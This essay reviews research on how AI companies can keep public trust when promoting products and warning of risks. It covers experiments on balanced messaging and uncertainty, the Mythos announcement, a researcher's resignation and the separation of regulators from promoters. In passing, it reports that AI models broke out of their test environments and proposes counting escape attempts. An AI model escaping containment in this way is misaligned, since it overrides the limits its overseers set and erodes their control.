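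*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argued that campaigners would mobilize more people by talking about concrete harms than by repeating authority figures' warnings of extinction. The focus groups support this only in part, because the concrete example made the talk of catastrophe more believable rather than replacing it. Participants also supported specific safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so support for regulation is a poor measure of whether people believe a warning.

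Warnings can also have an effect without a new incident. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* was an early test of news articles and videos, including warnings from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. It found that they raised awareness of the risk of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

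Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and none raised them. The attendees had chosen to come and were already unusually worried, and there was no comparison group. But the difference between newcomers and experts suggests that a warning has more effect on people who have not heard the arguments before. A campaign that makes the public familiar with the debate, including the industry's side of it, might leave fewer people who are easy to persuade.

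### Good and bad news about AI and the environment

The best experiment on AI messages so far tested messages about electricity use, not catastrophe. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short positive text, a short negative text or nothing. The positive text described how AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% when combined with other measures. The negative text warned that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each text cited either a scientific source or a news article.

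The table shows how each text changed people's answers compared with reading nothing. All scales run from −100 to 100.

| Opinion or intention | After the positive text | After the negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| They will use chatbots more | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
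| The government should subsidize AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

People who read no text gave AI's environmental impact an average score of 8.5. One positive paragraph raised the average to about 29 and one negative paragraph lowered it to about −21, which are large effects for such short texts. The consumers Scholderer studied hardly changed their minds about genetically modified food, but opinions about AI's energy use seem much less settled. Promoters could therefore persuade people of a specific benefit, at least for a few minutes.

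The negative text had a larger effect and also made people more pessimistic about AI's impact on humanity. This resembles trust asymmetry, but the experiment didn't measure whether people lost trust in anyone. The texts also differed in subject, since the positive one was about buildings and the negative one was about AI technologies in general, such as ChatGPT. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why only the negative text affected other opinions.

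The results for the affect heuristic are mixed. Learning that AI could save energy did not make people think it would be better for humanity, so an ad about one benefit may do little to calm unrelated fears. But the same information raised their willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription by 8.0 points. Chatbots have little to do with heating buildings, so some of the good feeling evidently carried over to other kinds of AI.

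It made little difference whether the text cited a scientific source or a news article. But neither source was selling AI, so the speaker may still matter. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in China that could fill this gap. In it, 635 adults read a mock post about an AI risk on the social network Weibo. The post came from an AI company, scientists, the government, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. Participants rated their trust in AI and in science before and after reading it, and also rated how credible the information was.

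Zhang released the data in June 2026, but no published results are known. With about 106 people per source, comparing any two sources would reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. The experiment could show whether people believe an AI company's warning less than a scientist's, but not whether promotion is the reason, because participants saw no promotion before the warnings.

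### Knowing who is trying to persuade

No known experiment has compared responses to an advertisement for AI with and without its sponsor's name. The closest studies concern chatbots that try to change people's opinions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew it intended to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation also offered some protection.

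By the same logic, an influencer's praise of AI should persuade fewer people if the post discloses who paid for it. The chatbot experiments do not test whether people would trust the promoter less after later learning of a hidden payment than after seeing an open advertisement.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, participants agreed more strongly that organizations using chatbots to persuade people should be publicly accountable (an average of 4.37) than that these organizations were untrustworthy (3.07) or harmed their own causes (3.09). This suggests that people may object to a method of persuasion without concluding that the organization behind it will lie about everything else.

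### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to selected partners because it feared that criminals could use it to find and exploit security flaws. Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and said that doomerism hadn't helped, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). But OpenAI soon released its own security tool and restricted access to that too, as Fast Company Middle East's *AI’s got a brand problem. The CEOs aren’t helping* pointed out. OpenAI may have done so because it found the same danger or because it saw that restricting access could help sell the tool.

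Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so his remark is weak evidence of how the public took the warning. Others believed the warning. Yoshua Bengio said Mythos' abilities called for urgent international cooperation, Fortune reported, and the US Treasury Secretary was also concerned.

This warning went against Anthropic's interest in one respect, since the company gave up sales by withholding the model. But the company did not appear to suffer. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February (Axios, *AI CEOs are scaring America*) and $965 billion in May (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Rapid revenue growth could explain the increase without Mythos, but anyone who suspected that frightening announcements were good for business had no reason to change their mind.

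An earlier decision hurt Anthropic more visibly. The company refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War blacklisted it. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults shortly before the Mythos announcement. Supporters of both parties praised the refusal, and some people treated the blacklisting as proof that Anthropic had been right.

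This suggests that people give a company credit when they can see what it lost by sticking to its principles. However, the question described the refusal and the punishment to respondents in terms favorable to Anthropic, and most respondents knew too little about AI companies to tell them apart. People who had never heard of the dispute would have had no reason to give the company credit.

The same respondents heard that Elon Musk had called AI a greater danger than nuclear warheads. Many took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk, and several said he was contradicting himself by warning about AI while building it. Some respondents therefore believed a promoter's warning while distrusting the promoter.

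### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives." He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The post had 169 million views by September 13, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

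Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could gain if fear raised the value of the whole industry. But someone trying to profit from fear would have had good reason to stay until he could keep his Anthropic shares too.

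Many people took the warning seriously. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually argues for beating China in the AI race, called the risk "scary as hell." According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, the warning's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards center. But the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, dismissed the reaction as a "doom loop," and the AI researcher Gary Marcus said he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone.

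Giving up the shares did not end the suspicion of marketing either. A commentary in The Daily Wire called the resignation "an op" and said it might be a marketing stunt, partly because Coxon might still profit from OpenAI. It cited early reposts by AI policy groups as evidence of coordination, since the groups shared a funder who had also invested in Anthropic. But groups that campaign on AI risk would want to share such a post anyway, and Coxon told Fox News that he had not coordinated with anyone. The commentary also said that people should take his concerns seriously, so readers could accept its account of his motives without dismissing the danger. In the Politico poll a few days later, 26% of Americans thought AI leaders' warnings were marketing.

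### Whether the cost made the difference

The theory of warnings against interest predicts that Coxon would be more convincing than Anthropic because he had visibly given something up. The difference in publicity is weaker evidence for this than it seems. His post already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported that he had forfeited his shares, so the forfeiture cannot explain the post's early spread, though people could see from the start that he had left his job.

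Other researchers had also left their jobs over safety, but far fewer people noticed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post with Jan Leike's May 2024 resignation from OpenAI, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 resignation from Anthropic, which drew about 1 million in two days. Axios noted that earlier critics had presumably left after their shares vested, so Coxon may have given up more. But if most of Coxon's audience did not yet know about the shares, this can't explain why it was almost 28 times as large as Leike's.

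Coxon also had unusual support from people who had not given anything up. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Another Anthropic researcher called Coxon's account "broadly accurate," and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Listeners who doubted one junior researcher could compare his account with those of several senior colleagues. But anyone who already suspected a publicity campaign might have found this agreement even more suspicious, as The Daily Wire did.

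Events over the summer probably helped too. Both companies' models broke out of their test environments between the Mythos announcement and Coxon's resignation. The Engagious groups suggest that this would have made fears like his seem more realistic, whoever expressed them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that his post came a day after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared, so the subject was already in the news.

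Lichtenberg emphasizes the backlash against data centers, which had given many people a grievance against AI companies. This explains well why Coxon reached more people than Leike or Hinton, who spoke before most people had an opinion about data centers. It explains the difference between Coxon and Mythos less convincingly, because polls in February and March, before the Mythos announcement, already showed that public opinion had turned against data centers, although opposition kept growing afterward.

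Chance may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade," in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A post that happens to spread quickly attracts replies from politicians and celebrities, which spread it further. The process works equally well for true and false claims, so Coxon's 169 million views do not show that people found him more credible than Leike, and some of those views came from people who thought he was wrong.

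The two warnings are also hard to compare because Anthropic was explaining a decision about who could use a product, while Coxon was telling people they might die. Pollsters did not ask the public whether it believed each warning, so there is no common measure of how people received them. The usual evidence that people dismissed Anthropic's warning is a competitor's insult, and the usual evidence that they accepted Coxon's is a view count.

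Researchers could directly test how a speaker's financial sacrifice affects a warning by giving all participants Coxon's words and randomly varying the description of him. Some would read that he had forfeited his shares, some that he had sold them for millions before leaving, and others that he still worked at the company. Asking separately about the danger and his motives would show whether a sacrifice makes the warning more convincing or only the speaker more admirable.

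### Amodei's case for delivering benefits

In August, before Coxon resigned, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for encouraging the public's dislike of AI and asked him to present a more positive image. Amodei replied on X that the dislike came from "a crisis of trust" that went back decades, not from his warnings. He doubted that "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" would help, because most people now saw the promise that AI would cure cancer as deceptive. He wrote that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

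According to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Amodei also argued that honesty about risk was no worse for a company's credibility than ignoring the risk, and might be better. Ma noted that Amodei had recently softened his prediction about white-collar jobs, and that Altman's message had changed in a similar way, as both men's companies prepared to go public. The two men may have reassessed the evidence, but people who already distrusted them could easily see a commercial motive.

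The evidence partly supports Amodei's doubts about advertising. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants disbelieved many of its claims about miraculous improvements in health, food production and the economy. They did not accept that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But Engagious was looking for messages that favored safety rules and treated this script as the opposition's, so a company's advertising agency might have written a better one.

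Amodei probably understates how many people believe in AI's medical benefits. Most people in the Annenberg survey expected AI to help medical research. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI. People can believe that AI will help medical researchers and still reject an advertisement that promises miracles. Brodeur and colleagues' positive text, which changed many opinions, described a limited benefit with specific numbers and didn't come from an AI company.

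It is also uncertain whether a cure would restore trust. Anthropic's survey found that 64% of Americans feared job losses from AI and 56% feared becoming dependent on it for thinking. Curing cancer would address neither fear. It would show that AI companies are competent, but surveys suggest that people doubt their honesty and intentions more than their competence. Still, people who judge speakers by their record might trust a company more if it kept an important promise.

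Everyday usefulness has not had this effect so far. Americans use AI more than a few years ago but like it less. Amodei could fairly reply that most of these benefits are small. Axios said the typical office worker uses AI for searches and better emails, and Fast Company Middle East mocked a promotional email that suggested asking ChatGPT to "draft a kind text asking to reschedule." Nobody knows yet how the public would respond if an AI company cured a major disease.

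Even if Amodei is right, his remedy would take years, and a company may need people to believe a warning next month. A cure might make grateful patients more likely to trust the company when it says a new model is dangerous, but it might also make them doubt that something so useful could be dangerous.

### The airline argument

In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) thinks Amodei's talk of safety is part of the problem. Airlines learned to keep safety out of their advertising, because telling passengers that a flight is safe reminds them that it might crash. Gioino cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work.

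Gioino's main example from AI is an Anthropic television advertisement called "There's hope in hard questions." It showed a burning house, facial recognition cameras scanning a crowd, a person sleeping on a city street and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" Altman, again speaking as a competitor, said he had thought it was satire. Gioino believes the public came away thinking that all AI companies, including Anthropic, were bringing about a dystopia, but cites no research on how viewers responded.

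Some experimental evidence suggests that talking about risk can alarm people without helping them. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that explaining the risks of using chatbots for health information reduced trust but did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. One participant concluded that AI could not be trusted, and another took a privacy example to mean that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

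Any loss of trust is bad for a company that wants customers, but its effect on the public depends on whether people trusted chatbots too much to begin with. The explanations would have been more useful if people had also learned which answers to check. Forlini (2026) similarly complained that Coxon's warning left people anxious without telling them what to do. Engagious' script avoided this problem by following the dangers with specific rules that people could support, such as government tests and an emergency "kill switch."

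The comparison with airlines is weaker where people are already afraid. An airline passenger may not think about a crash until an advertisement mentions one, but most Americans are already concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and silence from Anthropic would not make them forget it. Amodei reasonably argues that ignoring risks people already believe in could look evasive.

Gioino's own history also includes a case that supports a different lesson, that companies should not promise safety they cannot guarantee. In the 1980s, Pan Am ran a campaign insisting that it was safe and secure despite threats of hijackings and bombings. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert told Gioino that this finally persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe." Anthropic's advertisement raised doubts about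 AI, so a disaster would not contradict it the way the bombing contradicted Pan Am's campaign.

Airlines left danger out of their advertisements but kept it in the safety briefings that the law requires before each flight. An AI company that followed only the advertising rule would leave its customers knowing less about the risks than airline passengers do.

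## Messages that kept trust

Experiments on vaccines and nuclear power suggest that the airlines were partly right to keep danger out of their advertising. People who hear about a drawback can become less willing to accept a product, but they also tend to trust the speaker more. Most of these experiments measured trust right after a single message, so they show how a promoter might keep its credibility, but not how much that credibility would help if the promoter later gave a warning.

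### What it costs to mention a drawback

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested different descriptions of a vaccine on more than 13,000 people, half American and half Danish. Some read a vague, reassuring message, and others read one that openly described either good or bad features of the vaccine.

People who read about the vaccine's bad features became less willing to accept it but trusted the health authorities more. The vague message lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories, without making people more willing to accept the vaccine.

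Clear messages about neutral or positive facts increased support for the vaccine, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. So a promoter has to choose between acceptance and trust only when it has negative facts to disclose. A related experiment with more than 6,800 Americans and Danes, described in *Transparency Is Necessary but Not Sufficient to Reduce Skepticism* (Petersen, 2021), produced little evidence that openness alone made people less skeptical, unless the information disclosed showed that the vaccine was very safe and effective.

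Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, thinks openness is worth the loss of vaccine acceptance. He told Aarhus University that hesitancy caused by openness is "reason-based." Officials can still explain to someone worried about a known side effect why the vaccine may be worth having, but it is harder to reassure someone who suspects a cover-up. He also expects trust to help when people need another dose or the next health crisis comes.

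That later benefit is a prediction, because the experiments did not include a later crisis. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Batteux and colleagues, in which a cautious government representative kept more trust after worse news than a confident one did. Before hearing the worse figure, people who heard the cautious message were as willing to take the vaccine as those who heard the confident one. However, the cautious representative had admitted uncertainty about a benefit, not disclosed a harm.

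Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 out of 1,000 people would buy an AI product after a one-sided advertisement and 460 after an honest one. If the company later had to issue a warning, 400 would act on it after the one-sided advertisement and 480 after the honest one. The honest advertisement would lose the company 40 customers but protect 80 more people if a warning became necessary. If the chance of a warning is 10%, that is an average of 8 more people protected. The honest advertisement is then worthwhile only if protecting one person matters at least five times as much as losing one customer.

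Most people would probably consider that an easy choice when a flaw could empty someone's bank account. But the company loses sales by being candid, while most of the benefit goes to the people who are protected. A company that considers only its profits will therefore be less candid than the public would want. Health officials have a better excuse for leaving out a drawback, because people who refuse a good vaccine may die.

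### Balanced messages and skeptical readers

Petersen's participants read about either good or bad features. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested messages that contained both. They rewrote official texts to follow five rules that some of them had helped propose: inform rather than persuade, give a balanced account without false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance.

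In April 2021, 2,928 British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine took part in a study. Some read a text, adapted from the National Health Service's website, that encouraged vaccination and called the vaccines safe and effective. Others read a balanced version that gave figures for effectiveness and side effects and presented vaccination as a personal choice. The two groups rated the information almost equally trustworthy (averaging 5.28 and 5.39 on a seven-point scale) and were about equally likely to say they would get vaccinated.

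The second experiment concerned plans for a new nuclear power plant. Kerr and colleagues gave 1,034 people either a persuasive text, with arguments for the plant from government policy documents, or a balanced version. This time readers trusted the balanced text more. They rated their trust in the information at 4.92 on average, compared with 4.70 for the persuasive text, and their trust in the people who produced it at 4.63, compared with 4.35. Yet readers of the persuasive text supported the plant more.

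People supported the plant more after reading the persuasive text, even though they trusted it less than the balanced one. The researchers had not asked about support beforehand, so they could not tell whether the persuasive text had raised support or the balanced one had lowered it. A promoter who measured only support would choose the persuasive text without learning that people trusted it less.

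The balanced texts raised trust most among people who were already skeptical. For people whose view of nuclear power was one standard deviation more negative than average, the results imply that the balanced text raised trust in the information by almost half a standard deviation. It made practically no difference for people whose view was equally far on the positive side. The vaccine results were similar but weaker, with a gain of just under 0.2 standard deviations among skeptics. Only the most enthusiastic 14% of participants found the persuasive vaccine text slightly more trustworthy than the balanced one.

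This is encouraging for anyone who has to talk to Americans about AI, because so many of them are wary of it. It is consistent with Petersen's finding that openness does little to reduce skepticism, since a skeptic can find a message honest and still not want the vaccine or the power plant. A promoter that may later have to warn people should value being thought honest, even if it doesn't win their approval.

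Kerr and colleagues changed many things about each text at once, so nobody can tell which of the five rules mattered. They also did not name the source of the texts. People who know that a text comes from OpenAI or Meta might give it less credit for balance, or might be more impressed because they expected a sales pitch.

### Uncertainty in numbers and in words

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that how communicators admit uncertainty largely determines whether it makes them look incompetent, as many of them fear. In four online experiments, a total of 4,249 people read short news-style texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. One text gave the number of unemployed people in Britain as 1,484,000. Some readers also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000,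 while others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower."

Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range is precise enough to keep people from taking openness about uncertainty as a sign of incompetence.

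In a repeat of the test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article. Some versions gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, and others added "between 3.7% and 4.1%." Readers who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion about COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 participants. A range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

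A small hedge, such as calling a figure "estimated," did not make readers think the figure was any less certain. An AI company that adds this word to a forecast therefore does little to protect itself if the forecast is wrong, because most people will remember the forecast as a plain promise.

In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range of uncertainty around a number, but this made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers had nothing to compare the range with, so they may not have known whether it was wide. A company that gives a very wide range should explain in words how little it knows.

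Some people take even a range as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that 8% to 20% of participants in a group of earlier studies did so, while 25% to 49% took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence.

### Joint statements by opponents

A promoter can also write a message jointly with someone who has different interests. In *Dealing with information about complex issues*, Ter Mors (2009) gave 75 students at Leiden University the same report on carbon capture and storage, but told each of them that it came from an oil company, an environmental group or both together. Before reading it, students expected the company to concentrate on the economy and the environmental group on the environment. They expected the joint report to cover both equally.

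In a second experiment, 66 students also rated how valuable and complete the report was. Those who thought it was a joint report gave it an average of 4.94 out of 7, compared with 4.37 from those who thought it had a single author. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Students seem to have rated the joint report higher because they expected it to be better. Ter Mors and her colleagues later published the research as *Effective communication about complex environmental issues* (2010).

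The oil company's reputation did not improve in either experiment. The environmental group's reputation did not suffer, and in the first experiment students trusted the group more when it had worked with the company (5.16 compared with 4.37). A joint statement might therefore make a message more credible without making people trust the company behind it. That would still be useful for a warning, because a joint one from Leading the Future and Yoshua Bengio, for example, would be hard to dismiss as either an industry advertisement or an attack on the industry.

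Students may have valued the joint report because the two organizations seemed to want different things. A statement from several AI companies would not have this advantage, and one from a company and a campaign group it funds would lose it once people found out about the funding. Ter Mors asked only about the quality of the information, so the students who rated the joint report highly did not necessarily believe it more.

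In 2015, a Danish television documentary suggested that the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, was making girls ill. Vaccination fell steeply, although there was no evidence that the vaccine was unsafe. *Vaccination against HPV* reports that health professionals restated the evidence for its safety without success, so the Danish Health Authority planned a new campaign with the country's medical association and cancer society. The partnership suggests that the authority no longer thought its own word was enough, although it was not a joint statement by opponents, since the partners also supported the vaccine.

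### Being the first to report one's own bad news

Companies can sometimes limit the damage from bad news by announcing it before anyone else does, which researchers call "stealing thunder." *Softening the blow* (2013) reports that this considerably reduced the effect of negative information on consumers' opinions of a company without a good reputation, but made no difference for a company that already had one. The tactic helped because people found the company more trustworthy. Since most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, those companies may have more to gain from disclosing bad news first than well-liked firms.

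The kind of bad news may matter. In *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure*, people trusted a brand more overall when it revealed a problem itself than when someone else did, but the advantage appeared only when the brand had acted immorally, not when its product was harmful. On this evidence, an AI company would gain more from admitting that it had misled its users than from announcing a dangerous flaw in a model. Other researchers have found that self-disclosure also helps when a product is harmful, so this is far from settled.

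People also have to believe the confession is sincere. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that stealing thunder worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. This is a serious limitation for AI companies, because about a quarter of Americans already think AI leaders' warnings are marketing.

These studies compare a company that reveals its own bad news with one that somebody else exposes. They don't include a company whose secret never comes out, which is what a dishonest manager hopes for. They also treat a weaker reaction to the news as a success. But a company that needs its customers to stop using a dangerous product would want them to trust it more and stay just as alarmed, and it is unclear whether stealing thunder can achieve both.

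### Rewriting an advertisement

Suppose an AI company advertises a security tool with the words "Our AI finds the holes in your software before criminals do, so your business stays safe." A two-sided version, with invented facts, might read:

> In our tests, our AI found 60 to 70 of every 100 security flaws, so you will still need experts to check your software for the rest. We have tested it only on small programs, and it may do worse on large ones. Criminals can use AI like this too. In March we caught someone using ours to break into a company, and we closed the account. We make money from this tool, so we wrote this summary with a group that campaigns for stricter limits on it. You can read the full results.

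The table shows the evidence for each change.

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Drops the promise that businesses will stay safe | The confident speaker lost more trust when worse news arrived (Batteux and colleagues) |
| Gives a range for how many flaws the tool finds | Ranges hardly affected trust in the source, while vague words reduced it (van der Bles and colleagues) |
| Admits that the tool misses flaws and that criminals can use it | Openness about drawbacks increased trust (Petersen and colleagues) |
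| Describes the limits of the tests and leaves the decision to the reader | Both were features of the balanced texts, which skeptics trusted more (Kerr and colleagues) |
| Reveals the break-in | Self-disclosure helped companies without a good reputation (*Softening the blow*) |
| Names a critic as co-author | Students thought a joint report was more valuable and complete (ter Mors) |
| Says that the company makes money from the tool | Terwel's students trusted companies more when they gave an economic reason, though a later replication of similar work failed |

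The new version would make a later warning easier to give. If criminals began using the tool on a large scale, the company could say that a problem it had already described was getting worse. With the original advertisement, the company would have to explain why businesses were not safe after all.

The nuclear plant results suggest the company would probably lose some sales. It could limit the loss by giving precise figures for what the tool does well, since openness about good features increased support for the vaccine. The rewritten advertisement is about six times as long as the original, so many people would not finish it. A shorter version could keep the range and the sentence about criminals, which would matter most if the company later had to warn about misuse.

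Nobody has tested all these changes together. An advertisement also cannot fully follow the rule to inform rather than persuade. Kerr and colleagues point out that a message could include all the recommended information and still urge readers toward one choice, but they did not test such a message. Some readers might see the candor as a sales technique, as Monbiot did when Monsanto called for a public debate about GM food. The advertiser could partly answer them by publishing results that outsiders can check.

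### Risks without an agreed probability

The security tool is an easy case because the company can count the flaws it finds. The company has no similar way to measure the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in the next 20 years. The ranges that van der Bles and colleagues tested came from standard statistical methods and described the present, such as how many people were out of work. A range for the chance of an AI catastrophe would mostly show how much experts disagree, so people may react to it as they do to experts who contradict each other. In Rothman and colleagues' experiment, such contradictions made people resist unrelated health advice.

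A speaker who avoids numbers has to admit in words that nobody knows, and statements like this reduced trust in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments. Batteux and colleagues describe an earlier study of an imaginary pandemic in which officials said they were "not sure exactly how effective" a vaccine would be. People trusted those officials less and were less willing to take the vaccine. An honest speaker may have to accept some loss of trust, since the only way to avoid it would be to invent a precise number.

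*Communicating Scientific Uncertainty About the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Han, Scharnetzki et al., 2021) describes ambiguity aversion, a reaction in which scientific uncertainty makes a risk seem greater, distresses people and leads them to avoid making decisions. A vague warning about AI could therefore frighten people without getting them to act. An advertisement that admitted uncertainty could drive customers away even if the actual risk was small.

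Balance is harder to define when experts disagree about the evidence. LISAvienna, a Viennese life sciences organization, describes an experiment with two versions of a statement on the website of the CDC, the US public health agency. The earlier version said clearly that vaccines do not cause autism, while the newer one emphasized uncertainty about a possible link. People who read the newer version worried more about vaccine safety and were less inclined to get vaccinated. The scientific consensus shows that the added uncertainty was misleading. Experts have no similar consensus on whether AI could kill everyone, so a promoter could call a prominent warning false balance, and a critic could say the same of a brief one.

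The speaker's identity could also matter more with AI. Batteux and colleagues speculate that people may take uncertainty as incompetence in a doctor but as honesty in a politician. If an AI company says it doesn't know whether its technology could cause a catastrophe, people may ask why it is still building it. A health department that admits uncertainty about a vaccine can point out that the disease is dangerous too. AI companies sometimes argue that less careful rivals would build the technology anyway, but people who distrust the industry may not find that reassuring.

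Honesty about a distant risk may also go unrewarded for a long time. Participants in Batteux and colleagues' study learned within minutes that the vaccine was less effective than they had heard, so they could see that the cautious speaker had been closer to the truth. A company could be candid about catastrophic risk for 20 years without anything happening to prove it right. Meanwhile, it would lose customers to less candid competitors.

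A company could make such a warning more like the messages in these experiments by giving numbers for what it can measure, such as how often its models try to escape a test environment, and then explaining why experts disagree about what those numbers mean for the future. Outsiders could use the numbers to check whether the company was telling the truth. But readers might remember the precise test result and forget the more important uncertainty about what more powerful models will do.

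## Separating those who promote from those who warn

An AI company that rewrites its advertisements along these lines still profits when the public likes AI. Governments have sometimes instead given responsibility for safety to a body that does not promote the product. The United States tried this with nuclear power and aviation, Britain with food, and Japan with nuclear power. Within two years, most people who had heard of the British food regulator trusted it. Japan's nuclear regulator has won much less trust, and it is unclear whether the American reforms changed public trust.

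The earlier calculations with Bayes' rule suggest that separation should add more credibility to reassurances than to warnings. Criticism of a technology is no surprise from a body that doesn't promote it, but people have more reason to believe such a body when it says a danger has passed. British ministers lacked that credibility in 1996, when beef had become much safer.

Separating the two roles could also lead to warnings that a promoter would never give. For example, a regulator that had never promised complete safety could have published TEPCO's tsunami studies without contradicting itself.

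### Nuclear power and aviation in the United States

In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The commission tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back a new industry, according to *History*, an account by its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). On October 11, 1974, President Ford signed the law that ended this arrangement. Research and development went to a new energy agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Regulation went to the NRC, as Wellock and Boyle describe in *Atomic Fission* (2025).

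Winning public trust does not seem to have been the bill's main purpose. A Senate committee's report on the bill (U.S. Congress, 1974) listed bringing scattered energy research together as the first aim and upgrading nuclear regulation as the second.

Forty years later, NRC (2014) said that separating the regulator from the promoter had "led the way in ensuring credible oversight," but this is the regulator's opinion of itself rather than a measure of public opinion. The NRC acknowledged in the same article that some people still confused it with the Department of Energy, and those people could hardly trust the NRC more for being separate. The split's effect on trust would also be hard to isolate because the Three Mile Island accident happened only four years after the NRC opened.

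The aviation reform was smaller. A 1958 law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both to promote air travel and to regulate its safety. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* reports that this dual mandate drew criticism after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in May 1996. In the debate that followed, one senator summed up the FAA's instructions as "promote air commerce but keep an eye on safety as well" (Congressional Record). Congress changed the mandate in October 1996.

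The change may have been mostly a matter of wording. Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, said that, according to a note to the legislation, the change replaced "promote" with "encourage" and was not intended to alter how the FAA worked. Her remark comes from a PBS article quoted in an online forum for pilots, *The FAA's mission has changed awhile back regarding "promoting aviation"*. If she was right, the public had little reason to trust the FAA more, and few passengers probably noticed the new wording anyway. It is unclear whether trust in the FAA changed.

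### Food safety in Britain

Britain's Food Standards Agency took over food safety from the agriculture ministry in April 2000, after the BSE crisis. The agency was new, so nobody could compare trust in it before and after the reform. Just Food reported that in October 2000, 52% of people viewed the agency positively once they knew about it, and 75% of those who had received information from it thought that information was reliable.

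By early 2002, 71% of consumers had heard of the FSA, and about 80% of those trusted it, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002). That is about 57% of all consumers. In the earlier MORI survey, only about a third of people trusted the government on GM food and similar subjects. The questions were different, and people who had heard of a new agency may have been more inclined than others to trust it. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many people distinguished the FSA from the rest of the government that had reassured them about beef.

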